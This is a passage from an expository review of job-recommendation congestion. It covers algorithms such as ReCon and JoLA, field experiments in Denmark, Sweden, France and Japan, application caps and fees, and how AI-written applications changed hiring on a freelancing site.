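The recommender now learns from a plan for who would go where if the platform spread people out, as well as from the record of who applied for what. Suppose the scores start out equal to the chances in the three-candidate table and the plan is the best assignment. A's score of 0.9 for job 1, where the plan doesn't send A, adds −ln(0.1) = 2.30 to the loss. A's score of 0.8 for job 2, where the plan does send A, adds only 0.22. Training therefore sharply lowers A's score for job 1. The score then no longer estimates A's real chance of getting that job, so a platform that wants to tell people their odds would need a separate estimate.

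Mashayekhi and colleagues tested ReCon on ten days of applications from VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders, and ten days from the American job board CareerBuilder. With some settings of λ, it spread recommendations more evenly than the plain recommender and predicted applications about as well or slightly better. Training ReCon took longer than CAROT did, but the platform can keep updating the model as new applications arrive, without redoing the assignment as a separate step each time.

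*JoLA*, by Nathan and colleagues, is aimed at orphan postings, with the threshold at eight recommendations. One version of their method adds a penalty that averages, over all the orphans,

(8 − number of recommendations)²

A posting with seven recommendations adds 1 to the sum, and a posting with two adds 36, so training focuses on the postings furthest behind.

However, the penalty doesn't help the postings that need it most, those outside every candidate's top ten. JoLA estimates a posting's recommendations from how far its score exceeds each candidate's tenth-best score. Training changes scores in small steps and checks whether each step lowers the penalty. If a posting scores 0.55 for someone whose tenth-best posting scores 0.60, raising its score to 0.56 doesn't lower the penalty. Another version of JoLA adds a second penalty for postings with *more* than eight recommendations, which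 lowers their scores and makes room for postings that no one is shown.

Nathan and colleagues compared these versions with a plain recommender and ReCon on the same CareerBuilder data. The hit rate is the share of candidates whose top ten recommendations included at least one job they later applied for.

| Method | Hit rate | Postings that are not orphans | "Congestion" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommender | 0.55 | 35% | 0.92 |
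| ReCon | 0.55 | 38% | 0.94 |
| JoLA, penalty for unevenness | 0.48 | 72% | 0.99 |
| JoLA, penalty for orphans | 0.49 | 64% | 0.98 |
| JoLA, penalties for orphans and (lightly) for excess | 0.49 | 67% | 0.98 |
| JoLA, penalties for orphans and (heavily) for excess | 0.45 | 70% | 0.99 |

The "congestion" score is the normalised entropy of the recommendations, and despite its name, a higher score is better. CAROT and ReCon use the same quantity with a minus sign, so their best possible score is −1.

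The heaviest penalties double the share of postings that aren't orphans, meaning they get at least eight recommendations, from 35% to 70%. That is about 1,500 more postings. The hit rate falls from 0.55 to 0.45, or about 105 fewer hits among the 1,053 test candidates. It isn't clear which penalty is best, because the paper's text and table disagree about the version that penalises unevenness. The text gives a hit rate of 0.45 and 68% non-orphans, while the table gives 0.48 and 72%. If the table is right, penalising orphans directly had no advantage on this dataset.

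Some spreading seems possible without worsening matches. On a larger CareerBuilder dataset, with about 42,000 candidates and 41,000 postings, ReCon raised the share of non-orphans from 31% to 49% and kept the hit rate at 0.60. JoLA's unevenness penalty raised the share to 64%, but the hit rate dropped to 0.55. This would make sense if many postings have nearly tied scores. Swapping a candidate's tenth-best posting for an almost identical eleventh barely affects the match, but once those swaps run out, the platform can only spread candidates further by showing them jobs that suit them less.

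Nathan and colleagues don't study fairness between groups of candidates, but they argue for helping orphans as a matter of fairness to employers. Some firms don't advertise with the public employment service because they expect no applicants. If every posting got at least a few, more firms might advertise, and candidates would have more jobs to choose from. Nathan and colleagues hope this will happen in the long run, but their data can't test it.

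### Sharing out the top places

All of these methods divide job postings among candidates. Some platforms also recommend candidates to employers, so candidates compete for places on employers' lists. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) examines whether those places are shared fairly. In its model, a match requires both sides to show interest. One candidate envies another if the first would expect more matches in the second's places on employers' lists than in their own, whereas *FEIR* measures envy by comparing the jobs that candidates see.

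In a version of their example, two candidates both want to work for one employer, who always considers the first name on the list and considers the second half the time. If considered, the first candidate is certain to get a yes and the second has a 0.9 chance. Always putting the first candidate on top gives 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 expected matches. But the second candidate envies the first, because the top place would raise the second candidate's chance from 0.45 to 0.9. Taking turns at the top removes the envy and gives 0.75 + 0.675 = 1.425 expected matches, only 0.025 fewer.

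Tomita and Yokoyama reach this kind of arrangement by maximising *Nash social welfare*, the product of everyone's expected matches instead of the sum. Taking turns gives a product of 0.75 × 0.675 = 0.51, compared with 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 for the fixed order. Very low values reduce a product sharply, and one person with no matches makes it zero. Platforms can also choose a compromise by raising each person's expected matches to a power α and maximising the sum. When α is 1, this is the ordinary total, and as α approaches 0, the result approaches the Nash solution. Choosing α involves the same judgement as choosing ε in the Atkinson index, with α equal to 1 − ε.

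The Nash method can reduce the number of matches when candidates differ a lot. If the second candidate had only a 0.2 chance of a yes, the method would still give the two candidates equal turns in first place, because lowering one person's chances by a constant factor lowers every product by the same factor. The total would be 0.9 matches, compared with 1.1 if the stronger candidate always came first, and half the time the employer would start with a probably unsuitable person. A platform using this method needs a minimum standard for who gets onto the list.

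In simulations with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, Tomita and Yokoyama compared several methods. These are the results when nobody was generally more popular than anyone else:

| Method | Expected matches | Cases of envy among the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Show people in order of the viewer's own liking | 78.9 | 892.9 |
| Maximise total matches | 136.4 | 20.5 |
| Maximise Nash social welfare | 136.0 | 0.1 |

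The approach that ignored whether interest was mutual did by far the worst on both matches and envy. Even when everyone agreed completely about who was attractive, the Nash method left an average of only 2.5 cases of envy among the 75.

The real-world data in these experiments come from dating, and the model lets one employer match with any number of candidates, so a match is closer to an interview than to a hire. For jobs with one position, the Nash idea gives a different answer. With the three candidates, it always sends A to job 2. It sends B to job 1 57.5% of the time and C the other 42.5%, and whichever of them doesn't see job 1 sees job 3. A's chance of being hired is 0.80 and B's is 0.59. C's chance rises from 0.30 to 0.47, while the expected number of hires falls from 1.90 to 1.86. C would still rather have B's share of job 1, so some envy remains. Tomita and Yokoyama's guarantee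 against envy assumes that one person can be at the top of several lists, which isn't possible when each candidate can have only one job.

### What old records can't show

Nearly all of these results come from running the methods on old records, which shows what each method would have recommended but not whether anyone would have applied. CareerBuilder released its data for a competition in 2012, the French tests use hires from 2018 and 2019, and the VDAB applications date from the last ten days of 2018.

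As in the MUSE audit, a recommended job counts as a miss if the candidate would have liked it but never saw it. JoLA's fall in hit rate from 0.55 to 0.45 may therefore overstate what candidates would lose. It could also understate the loss, since someone who applied for one job in a top ten might have been less interested in the other nine.

The smaller CareerBuilder dataset also lacks the postings that matter most here, those that nobody applied for, because Mashayekhi and colleagues kept only candidates and postings with at least four applications. Postings without applicants are common at public employment services.

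The French estimates depend even more on behaviour, because they assume that everyone applies for the posting at the top of their list. Crowding does less harm if few people follow the advice. Under the plain recommender, if only one candidate in ten applies, the median candidate has about nine stronger rivals instead of 90, and an application has about a 3% chance of success, by a rough calculation with the same formula. With the transport plan, the chance is about 4.5%, which is one and a half times as high, instead of a hundred or more times as high.

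If fewer than about one in 40 candidates apply, the plain recommender is better for the median candidate, because there are too few rivals to justify a weaker match. The job seekers in Lahore applied for only about one in 500 of the jobs texted to them. The threshold would be lower on a site that shows the same posting to far more people, or shows each person ten postings instead of one. A platform therefore needs to know how often people act on its recommendations before deciding how much to spread candidates out. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, a 2026 study of New York's school admissions, notes that the French employment service has since tried congestion-aware recommendations with real job seekers.

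## What happened when recommendations were changed in live labour markets?

Researchers have to change the recommendations on a live platform to find out whether candidates follow them and who loses out when they do. Even then, the usual kind of experiment can give the wrong answer.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

An ordinary A/B test is unreliable here because the two groups of candidates compete for the same jobs.

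Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 20 jobs, and employers will fill all 20 whatever the platform does. The platform helps 50 people, which makes each of them twice as likely to get a job as someone without help. They get about 13 of the jobs and the other 50 people get about 7. An A/B test would show that help doubles a person's chances, from 13% to 27%, even though the total number of people hired is still 20. If the platform helped all 100, everyone would have a 20% chance, the same as if it had helped nobody.

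A test can also miss a real benefit. Suppose the platform instead sends 50 people to 20 jobs in the next town that would otherwise have had no applicants. Employers there hire 20 of them, and the 50 people who stayed compete only with each other for the first town's 20 jobs. Both groups have a 40% chance of being hired, so the test shows no effect, although twice as many people find work as would have otherwise.

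Researchers can measure these spillovers by randomising whole regions, as Bhole and colleagues suggested for applicant counts. They can also vary the share of people treated between regions and see whether the benefit shrinks as the share grows. Or they can randomise postings as well as candidates, and check whether untreated candidates do worse at the postings the platform recommends to others.

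### Finding the best list for one candidate

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied and colleagues report two French experiments that tested which ranking serves a candidate best, leaving competition aside. The public employment service emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region in March 2022 and another 150,000 in June 2023. In the first experiment, 18,947 people opened a list of ten postings picked by a randomly assigned algorithm, and in the second, 30,973 did. Everyone got recommendations, so the experiments can compare algorithms but can't show whether recommendations help.

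The 2022 experiment compared ranking postings by the candidate's hiring prospects, ranking them by the candidate's stated wishes, and three mixtures of the two. The most successful mixture started with postings that ranked high on at least one of the two scores, kept the half with the best hiring prospects, and sorted those by the candidate's wishes. Candidates gave its postings the highest ratings and clicked on about 4.8% of them, compared with 4.2% for the ranking by wishes alone. They applied for fewer than 1% of postings under every algorithm, and the researchers could trace only three hires to the recommendations.

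For the 2023 experiment, Bied and colleagues added predictions of whether a candidate would apply. Two of the new algorithms led to about twice as many applications as the ranking by the candidate's wishes. One predicted applications, and the other predicted hires using the application prediction and the candidate's wishes as inputs.

The researchers then estimated how close each algorithm came to the best possible ranking. In their model, the value of showing someone a posting is proportional to

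p × [−ln(1 − a)]

where *a* is the chance that the person applies and *p* is the chance that an application succeeds. People who are more likely to apply for a job also tend to gain more from getting it, so the value rises slightly faster than *a* does. If *a* is 50%, the value is 39% higher than *p* × *a*. If *a* is 1%, it is only 0.5% higher. Since people rarely apply for recommended jobs, ranking postings by *p* × *a*, the overall chance of a hire, is almost as good as the ideal ranking. The algorithm that predicted hires with the extra inputs came very close to the ideal. Even so, a single recommendation had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a hire.

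The model leaves out competition, so "best possible" means best for one candidate while everyone else's list stays the same. The experiments involved so few applications that they would hardly have caused any crowding, so they can't show how the ranking would work if every job seeker in the region followed it.

### Denmark: advice that works until most people have it

A Danish experiment tested what happens as more people get the same kind of online job search advice. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied all 92,098 people who were registered as unemployed and receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week, so nearly all would come across the advice.

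One group saw up to three alternative occupations. These were the most common new occupations among unemployed people who had previously worked in an occupation the person was looking for work in. A second group saw the number of postings within 50 km in the occupations they had already chosen. A third group saw both, and a control group saw general information about the website.

The researchers also randomised the share of job seekers who got advice in each of Denmark's 98 municipalities. The share was zero in ten municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. Because people apply for jobs across municipal borders, the researchers measured the share across each person's own municipality and its neighbours combined. That share ranged from 10% to 91%.

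A simple comparison of people with and without advice found little difference. Over a year, people who were shown the number of postings worked 2.2% more hours and earned 1.9% more than the control group. The other two kinds of advice had no clear effect.

The results looked very different when Altmann and colleagues separated areas by the share of people advised. The table shows how many more hours advised people worked over the year than unadvised people in the same kind of area. The average across everyone was 779 hours.

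| Advice | Under 50% advised | 50–75% advised | Over 75% advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative occupations | +76 | +3 | −13 |
| Number of postings | +73 | +20 | −6 |
| Both | +52 | +4 | −10 |

In areas where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind of advice on its own raised working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%. Where more than three-quarters got advice, those who received it did no better than the control group.

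Unadvised people did not lose out. If anything, they earned slightly more as the share of advised people grew, though this result is only borderline significant. Advised people mostly crowded each other, which makes sense because the software drew its suggestions from the same short list for everyone with the same target occupation.

The estimates for alternative occupations allow a rough calculation of the overall effect. An advised person in an area where almost nobody else has advice earns 18,412 kroner more over the year. For every extra ten percentage points of people advised, each advised person earns 1,828 kroner less and each unadvised person earns 792 kroner more. If *s* is the share of people advised, the average gain per job seeker is

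s × (18,412 − 18,280s) + (1 − s) × 7,920s

This comes to about 6,600 kroner when half of the people get advice, 5,000 when a quarter or three-quarters do, and just over 100 when everyone does. Without the uncertain gain to unadvised people, the peak falls to about 4,600 kroner but still occurs when about half get advice.

A public service would find it hard to justify giving useful advice to only half of those who need it, unless it had a fair way to choose them. Altmann and colleagues suggest choosing those who benefit most. In the areas with a low share of advised people, all three kinds of advice tended to help people more if they had been unemployed for longer than the median of 109 days, although the difference was clear only for advice about the number of postings. Suggesting alternative occupations raised hours about four times as much for people looking in occupations with few postings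 per job seeker.

Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, tested this kind of targeting by sending people looking for work in occupations with few postings suggestions of alternative occupations and a comparison of the prospects. After 18 months, employment, hours and income were all 5–6% higher among unemployed people in labour markets with long-standing shortages of jobs. Advice like this may also help people who stay in the crowded occupation, since they face fewer rivals.

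The size of the Danish gains is less certain than their pattern. The largest gains come from a small part of the country, because a local share of advised people under half could only occur near one of the ten municipalities without advice. Every other municipality had a share of at least about 60%. The largest gains are also surprisingly big given that, across all areas, the advice raised the share of applications going to suggested occupations from 26.5% to only about 27.1%. The researchers' own short summary for IZA World of Labor gives the gains as "more than 5%".

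The direct evidence of crowding is also thinner than the evidence on earnings. Altmann and colleagues compared the number of applications per posting in the occupations people applied to. Where few people had advice, advised people applied to occupations with about half as many applications per posting as the occupations unadvised people applied to. Where most people had advice, advised people faced more competition than unadvised people, mainly because competition fell for unadvised people. Competition for advised people rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

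### Sweden: 59 million recommendations

The Swedish public employment service runs Platsbanken, a job board that carries almost all of the country's postings. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, built a recommender for the site that used only clicks. It used each candidate's clicks over the previous 30 days to recommend postings that people with similar clicks had viewed. It retrained every day and picked up to ten postings for each person, with the first four shown at the bottom of the page.

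The researchers expected this kind of recommender to suggest the same popular postings to many people, so they removed any posting with more than 200 clicks in the past 30 days, which excluded about 15% of postings. On average, the recommended postings were older and less popular than the ones candidates clicked on by themselves.

The experiment ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and covered 1.9 million candidates and 605,000 postings. Half of the candidates saw recommendations, and half of the postings could appear in them. For the last five months, the researchers also excluded some local labour markets from the experiment. They divided each commuting zone outside Stockholm into high-skill and low-skill markets, matched similar markets in pairs, and removed one market from each pair.

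Candidates with recommendations clicked on recommended postings 44% more often and on other postings 1% less often, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. They were 0.65% more likely than the control group to be employed within six months (about 0.6% in a later version of the study). If 40% of the control group had jobs, a rise of 0.65% would mean about 26 more people in work for every 10,000 candidates.

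To see how much of this gain came from other candidates, Le Barbanchon and colleagues checked whether people were hired by the employers the software recommended to them. Recommendations raised the chance of this by about 2%. They split this increase into three parts. Candidates sent more applications, which alone would have raised the chance by 3.1%. The extra applications were less likely to succeed, which reduced the increase by about one percentage point. Extra competition reduced it by only about 0.05 points.

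The experiment could measure competition because it randomised postings as well as candidates. Candidates in the control group applied equally often to postings the software recommended to others and to postings it didn't, but they were 1.5% less likely to get a job at the recommended ones, presumably because they had more rivals there. A comparison with markets that had no recommendations showed no sign of large losses for employers whose postings the software left out.

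Candidates who were young, unemployed or had little education were about twice as likely as others to move into a recommended job because of the recommendations, which is encouraging for fairness between candidates. Employers gained less. Recommended postings got about 2% more applications, but firms with more recommended postings did not hire noticeably more people.

Sweden's recommendations may have caused less crowding than Denmark's advice because each candidate got a personal list without the most popular postings. They also raised total clicks by only 0.4%, which can't add much competition. But only half of Sweden's candidates saw recommendations, and in Denmark the advantage of getting advice disappeared when most people had it. The Swedish result doesn't show what would happen if everyone had a more persuasive recommender.

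### France: steering people towards firms that hire

The French public employment service runs La Bonne Boîte, a website that points job seekers to firms likely to hire, whether or not those firms have advertised a job. Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) used it for an experiment that randomised about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. Job seekers in the treatment group got emails encouraging them to apply to particular firms.

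The researchers chose the firms using a model of the local labour market that accounted for competition among job seekers. Sending a candidate to a firm in another occupation reduces competition in the candidate's own occupation, but the firm is less likely to hire someone who has never done that work. The researchers used the model to look for the balance that would get the most people into jobs. In an early analysis, they estimated that moving people out of crowded markets helped the job seekers who stayed there more than it hurt those already looking in the other markets.

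The emails helped women find work but made no detectable difference for men. This could be because women and men had been searching differently, because the model suggested different firms to them, or because employers responded to them differently. If women had been missing out on the recommended firms, a gain for them would narrow an existing gap. But the people who faced extra competition at those firms could also have been women, and this can't be seen by comparing average effects by gender.

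### Timee: popular jobs with no shifts

On Timee, the Japanese platform for single shifts, a recommendation can fail even if the worker likes the job. A restaurant describes a job such as dishwashing once, in a *template*, and then posts individual shifts from it. Workers mark templates as favourites and get a notification when a new shift appears. The first worker to apply gets the shift automatically, without an interview. Popular shifts fill quickly, so people who rarely open the app depend on notifications from their favourites.

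Sekiya and colleagues studied the tab that suggests templates to workers, 16 at a time. The existing software picked the templates each worker was most likely to mark as a favourite. It ignored how many people had already done so and how often the employer posted shifts. Workers who followed its suggestions could end up with a list of attractive jobs that rarely had work. Employers with many empty shifts might get few recommendations because their jobs looked less appealing.

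An extra favourite also does not help an employer whose shifts already fill. A Timee employer has to take the first person who applies, whereas a café hiring a permanent barista may want to choose between several applicants. Spreading workers across employers is therefore easier to justify on Timee than on an ordinary job board.

The researchers first set the same limit for every template, showing it to at most 25 workers in each round of recommendations. This helped, but a warehouse with dozens of empty shifts got the same limit as a shop that rarely posted one. A better version based each template's limit on how many places the employer had recently posted and how many were still empty. However, workers had to pick one at a time, because each pick used up part of a template's limit, and this was too slow for a platform with more than a million active users a month.

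### How the new algorithm works

The version that Timee tested replaces the limits with a score for each template, which measures how much exposure it currently needs. The software converts the scores into thresholds at the start of each round, so it can then build every worker's list separately. It works like this:

1. Sort the templates from the highest score to the lowest. A template's threshold is its own score plus the scores of all the templates below it, divided by the total.
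2. Put the workers in random order and give every place on every worker's list a time between 0 and 1. For worker *i* out of *N*, place *s* on a list of *c* has the time

   z = (s − 1 + (i − 1)/N) / c

3. Fill each place with the template that the worker is most likely to favourite, choosing only from those whose threshold is at least *z*. If none is left, ignore the thresholds for that place.
4. After the round, raise the score of each template by 50 for every place that the employer posted and by another 125 for every place that stayed empty.
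5. Add up all of these increases and subtract the same total from the scores, in proportion to how often the software recommended each template.

Before the first step, the software caps each template's score at 1/*c* of the total and shares any excess among the other templates, because a template can appear only once on a worker's list.

In this example, there are four templates and ten workers, each with a list of two. The first four columns show the round's starting point and what employers posted, and the remaining columns show how the scores change.

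| Template | Score | Threshold | Places posted (empty) | Increase | Times recommended | Decrease | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 400 | 1.0 | 1 (0) | 50 | 8 | 240 | 210 |
| Hotel | 300 | 0.6 | 2 (0) | 100 | 6 | 180 | 220 |
| Shop | 200 | 0.3 | 0 (0) | 0 | 5 | 150 | 50 |
| Warehouse | 100 | 0.1 | 4 (2) | 450 | 1 | 30 | 520 |

The sixth worker's list has two places, with times 0.25 and 0.75. The software can fill the first with the café, the hotel or the shop, and it chooses the shop if the worker likes the shop best. It can fill the second only with the café, even if the worker prefers the hotel. The warehouse is available only for the earliest places on the first three workers' lists.

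The warehouse then leaves two jobs unfilled, and its score jumps from last to first. In the next round, the software can recommend it for any place on anyone's list. The shop posted no jobs but got five recommendations, so its score falls to 50. A template that employers need to fill but workers don't find appealing will keep gaining points until it gets more exposure.

### What the simulation showed

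Sekiya and colleagues tested the methods in a simulation with 838 templates and 1,000 workers, using 2024 data from Hokkaido. They ran each method until the number of favourites levelled off, then measured how many workers looking for a shift found one.

| Method | Workers who found a shift | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Same limit for every template | 64.2% | 75.3% |
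| Limits based on empty places, workers pick in turn | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Thresholds based on empty places | 70.0% | 82.2% |

The new algorithm concentrated recommendations more than the existing software did. Templates that posted shifts regularly got about 36 recommendations per round and the rest got about 3, whereas the existing software gave both groups about 19. The new algorithm would look less fair on a Gini coefficient of exposure, although more workers found shifts and fewer places stayed empty. Exposure better matched the number of places available, an improvement that simple counts of exposure don't measure.

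Small employers may still have a complaint, because the new algorithm was much better at filling shifts for templates with many places but did relatively poorly for those with few. A family restaurant that needs one extra person on a Saturday gets less exposure than a warehouse that needs thirty, and if the restaurant's shift stays empty, its score rises by only 175 points. At Jobindex, in Denmark, sales managers thought that a small firm should be able to reach the same candidates as a large one. An algorithm that aims to fill as many places as possible doesn't guarantee this.

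### Aomori against Iwate

Timee then tried the algorithm on real workers in northern Japan. From 12 January to 11 February 2026, workers in Aomori prefecture got the new recommendations, while those in neighbouring Iwate kept the old ones. The researchers chose between the two prefectures at random. Mountains and poor transport links separate them, so few people work across the border. If the researchers had randomised individual workers instead, those with the new recommendations could have taken shifts from the others.

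They compared the change in Aomori with the change in Iwate, using 2–11 January as the starting point:

effect = (Aomori after − Aomori before) − (Iwate after − Iwate before)

This removes anything that affected both prefectures equally, such as a public holiday. These are the results per day:

| Measure | Estimated effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Workers matched to shifts | +9.0 | ±8.6 |
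| New favourites | −40 | ±102 |
| Workers shown each template | +0.57 | ±0.50 |
| Share of places filled | −0.2 points | ±1.4 points |

The share of templates that the software showed to three or fewer workers in a day also fell by about six percentage points. The average number of workers shown each template is less informative because it covers only templates that someone saw that day, so it can rise when the software stops showing some templates.

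Under the new algorithm, workers were about half a percentage point more likely to favourite a recommendation each time they saw one than under the old software, which had been built to maximise that likelihood. The overall rate was about 37%. Sekiya and colleagues think the increase was partly because the new algorithm showed people the same template less often. Workers were also slightly less likely to favourite a template that had open shifts on the day they saw it, perhaps because they took the empty places as a sign that the job was unpopular. Researchers did not find this kind of herding when Facebook showed applicant counts.

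The rise in matches is hard to reconcile with the unchanged share of places filled. Employers posted just under ten thousand shifts in each prefecture over the 41 days, or about 240 a day. If each shift had one place, nine more matches a day should have raised the share filled by nearly four points, well outside the margin of error. The discrepancy would be smaller if some shifts had several places. Employers in Aomori may also have happened to post more shifts during the test, which would have increased matches under either algorithm.

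Sekiya and colleagues argue that the test was too short to affect the share of places filled, because workers build up their favourites slowly. In their simulation, only about 60% of the eventual gain in workers finding shifts had appeared after 25 rounds. There was also less room to improve, because employers in both prefectures were already filling 84–85% of their places before the test, compared with 67% in the simulation.

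A bigger problem is that the experiment had only two regions. If the new algorithm had no effect, Aomori would still have had about an even chance of coming out ahead of Iwate. The margins of error reflect how much the results varied from day to day, but they can't account for something that affected one prefecture for the whole month, such as heavy snow or a large employer starting a recruitment drive. The researchers caution against strong statistical conclusions.

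Japan has 47 prefectures, so Timee could run the same test in ten pairs of similar prefectures. If the new algorithm had no effect, the prefecture using it would do better in all ten pairs only about once in a thousand times.

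## Would it help to limit applications or charge for them?

Timee eased crowding by limiting how often it showed popular jobs. A platform can also reduce applications without changing its recommendations, by closing a posting once enough people have applied, charging for applications, or warning candidates that a job doesn't suit them. Candidates presumably apply because they expect to benefit, so the case for interfering rests on the harm their applications do to other people.

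### What one application costs everyone else

A candidate weighs their chance of getting the café's job against the trouble of applying. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, point out two effects this leaves out. The café gains from having one more person to choose from, which is a reason to want more applications. But if the café hires the new applicant, it turns down someone else who would have had the job, which is a reason to want fewer. The café also has to read every application.

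Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer hires the best of them. With *A* applicants, the best has an expected quality of A/(A + 1), so the *n*th applicant raises it by

1 / (n(n + 1))

Suppose a perfect hire is worth $100, split equally between worker and employer, and applying takes $1 worth of time. The ninth applicant adds $1.11 to the expected value of the hire and the tenth adds 91 cents, so nine applicants would be best. But with A applicants, each expects to receive 50/(A + 1) dollars, which covers the $1 of time until there are 49 applicants. The 49th adds four cents to the value of the hire. Nine applicants leave a surplus of $81 after the cost of applying, and 49 leave $49. If reading each application costs the employer 50 cents, the 49 applicants leave only $24.50.

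With other numbers, there would be too few applications. If workers got only 5% of the value, just four would apply, and the employer would want more. Only an experiment can show whether a real platform has too many applications or too few.

### A cap that employers could lift

*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports an experiment on limiting applications in a large online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. Over four months, the platform put a "soft cap" on a random half of about 46,000 postings, hiding each one from new applicants once it had 50 active applications or was five days old. Employers could reopen a posting by pressing one button, but only about 7% did, according to Horton and Vasserman's slides on the same experiment.

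The cap reduced applications by 11% on average. Most postings lost about two applicants, and the busiest lost far more. About a tenth of postings were busy enough for the limit of 50 to matter, but they received about 40% of all applications. Employers with capped postings were just as likely to hire someone, and Horton and colleagues found no discernible change in the quality of the match. Wages, hours worked and feedback stayed about the same. Employers hired far fewer people who applied after about the 55th applicant, and hired earlier applicants instead.

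So this platform did have too many applications, at least on its busiest postings. Horton and Vasserman infer that for many employers, extra applicants weren't worth pressing a button to get. Some employers may not have noticed the button, but hiring didn't suffer either way. The button still matters for an employer like Amazon, which can't recruit 50 drivers from 50 applicants.

The same worker's chance of getting a job was about 17% higher at capped postings than at uncapped ones. This may overstate the effect of a universal cap, because people who found a capped posting closed could apply to an uncapped one and make it more crowded. The workers could already see each posting's age and roughly how many people had applied, so a cap might have a larger effect on a site that hides this information.

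A cap does little for overlooked employers. On the job board with ten postings, a limit of 50 applications per posting would lower the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.66 and shrink the average applicant's pool from 71 people to 40. But the two postings with no applicants would still have none unless some of the 60 people turned away applied there. The five-day rule could even hurt postings that get few applications, because losing two applicants matters more to an employer with eight than to one with forty.

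### Paying for a place at the top

Some platforms charge candidates instead. On the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, workers already paid for most applications in "coins" costing 15 cents each. In September 2021 the platform began letting them bid extra coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. The bids were secret, and each winner paid the lowest winning bid.

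For a random 35% of employers, the bids had no effect, and the platform refunded the coins. Workers didn't know which employers these were. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of paying from the differences between people who pay and people who don't. These are the chances that an application led to a hire:

| | Bids had no effect | Paid applications came first, with a label |
|---|---|---|
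| Worker did not get a paid place | 1.50% | 1.29% |
| Worker got a paid place | 3.02% | 3.93% |

In the first column, payers did twice as well as non-payers even when they got nothing for their bid. They were stronger candidates, chose jobs that suited them better, or tried harder. When the paid places were real, the gap widened by 1.1 percentage points. The researchers' preferred estimate, which allows for differences between workers and between jobs, is 1.2 points, or 41%. About four-fifths of this effect came from being at the top, and the rest from the label telling employers that the applicant was "Highly Interested".

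Some of that widening came from non-payers' chances falling by about a seventh. Employers made no more hires than before, so the payments moved jobs from some applicants to others. Employers also didn't hire faster or give better feedback.

Filippas and colleagues argue that employers can still learn something useful from who pays. Paying raised an applicant's chance of getting an interview but not the chance of being hired after one, so weak candidates gain less from it and have less reason to pay. But this works only among people who can afford it. An employer can't distinguish a keen applicant with no money from one who isn't very interested. A $3 bid is about seven minutes' work for someone who earns $25 an hour and 36 minutes' work for someone who earns $5. In the experiment, the applicants who paid had already been getting about twice as many contracts as those who didn't, and they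 asked for higher hourly pay.

Paying did help newcomers who tried it. In proportion to their low starting chances, they gained at least as much as experienced workers did.

A platform could get similar information without charging. Filippas and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn could give each member a few "Premium" applications a month to use on the jobs they want most. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work by Coles and colleagues in which letting applicants signal their interest could make them better off. If everyone has the same number of signals, where candidates use them shows which jobs they want most, whatever their income.

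### Paying to apply at all

A mandatory fee for each application affects more people than an optional one. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines a large online labour market that introduced a mandatory fee. Matching improved, and workers applied less, chose jobs that suited them better, and put more effort into standing out. But they also became more cautious, keeping to jobs that needed familiar skills and becoming less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A fee may therefore further discourage people who already hold back from applying.

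Filippas, Fradkin and Horton (2023), in *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful*, tested how application fees affect newcomers to a job platform. Each application cost one to six coins, at 15 cents a coin. The platform normally gave new workers 20 coins, worth $3, but in late 2020 it randomly gave some of 753,609 newcomers 40, 60 or 80 instead.

Among those with the usual 20 coins, about 13% applied for a job within three months, but only 1.3% bought more coins. Many stopped applying exactly when their free coins ran out. People given 80 coins sent 48% more applications, the share who got hired rose from about 1.3% to 1.7%, and average earnings rose by 12%. The fee had evidently been keeping some people from jobs they could get. The researchers found little evidence that these gains came at other workers' expense.

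Even so, Filippas, Fradkin and Horton conclude that the extra coins did more harm than good on average. The added applications were less likely to succeed, and almost everyone who sent them still found no work. The extra earnings would have been worth the effort only if the time spent on each application was worth no more than 45 to 79 cents, or two to three minutes at $15 an hour. The researchers estimate that applications took longer.

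An average like this combines the few people who found work with the many who didn't. The researchers acknowledge that the subsidy may be worthwhile if society cares a lot about newcomers getting a start. Fees could spare most newcomers wasted effort and still be unfair to those who would have succeeded with a few more tries.

### When writing takes no time

Writing an application used to take long enough to put some people off, but AI has made it much faster. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* compares about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average number of applications per posting rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers considered rose only from about 12 to 17. An application's chance of winning the job fell by more than half.

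Employers also lost a way of judging applicants. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well each application responded to the posting. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a grade one standard deviation higher went with the same increase in the chance of winning as a bid $26 lower. By 2024, the same difference in grade was equivalent to a bid only about $15 lower. Applications written with the platform's own AI tool tended to get better grades when they took less time, so a well-tailored letter no longer showed that the applicant had read the posting carefully.

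The researchers then simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost little, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. The simulation is more extreme than the 2024 data, in which good applications still made some difference.

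This probably hurts able newcomers most. A worker's visible record, such as ratings and past jobs, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability, but employers now have little else to judge by. Newcomers have no record, and they now send about a fifth of the applications, up from an eighth.

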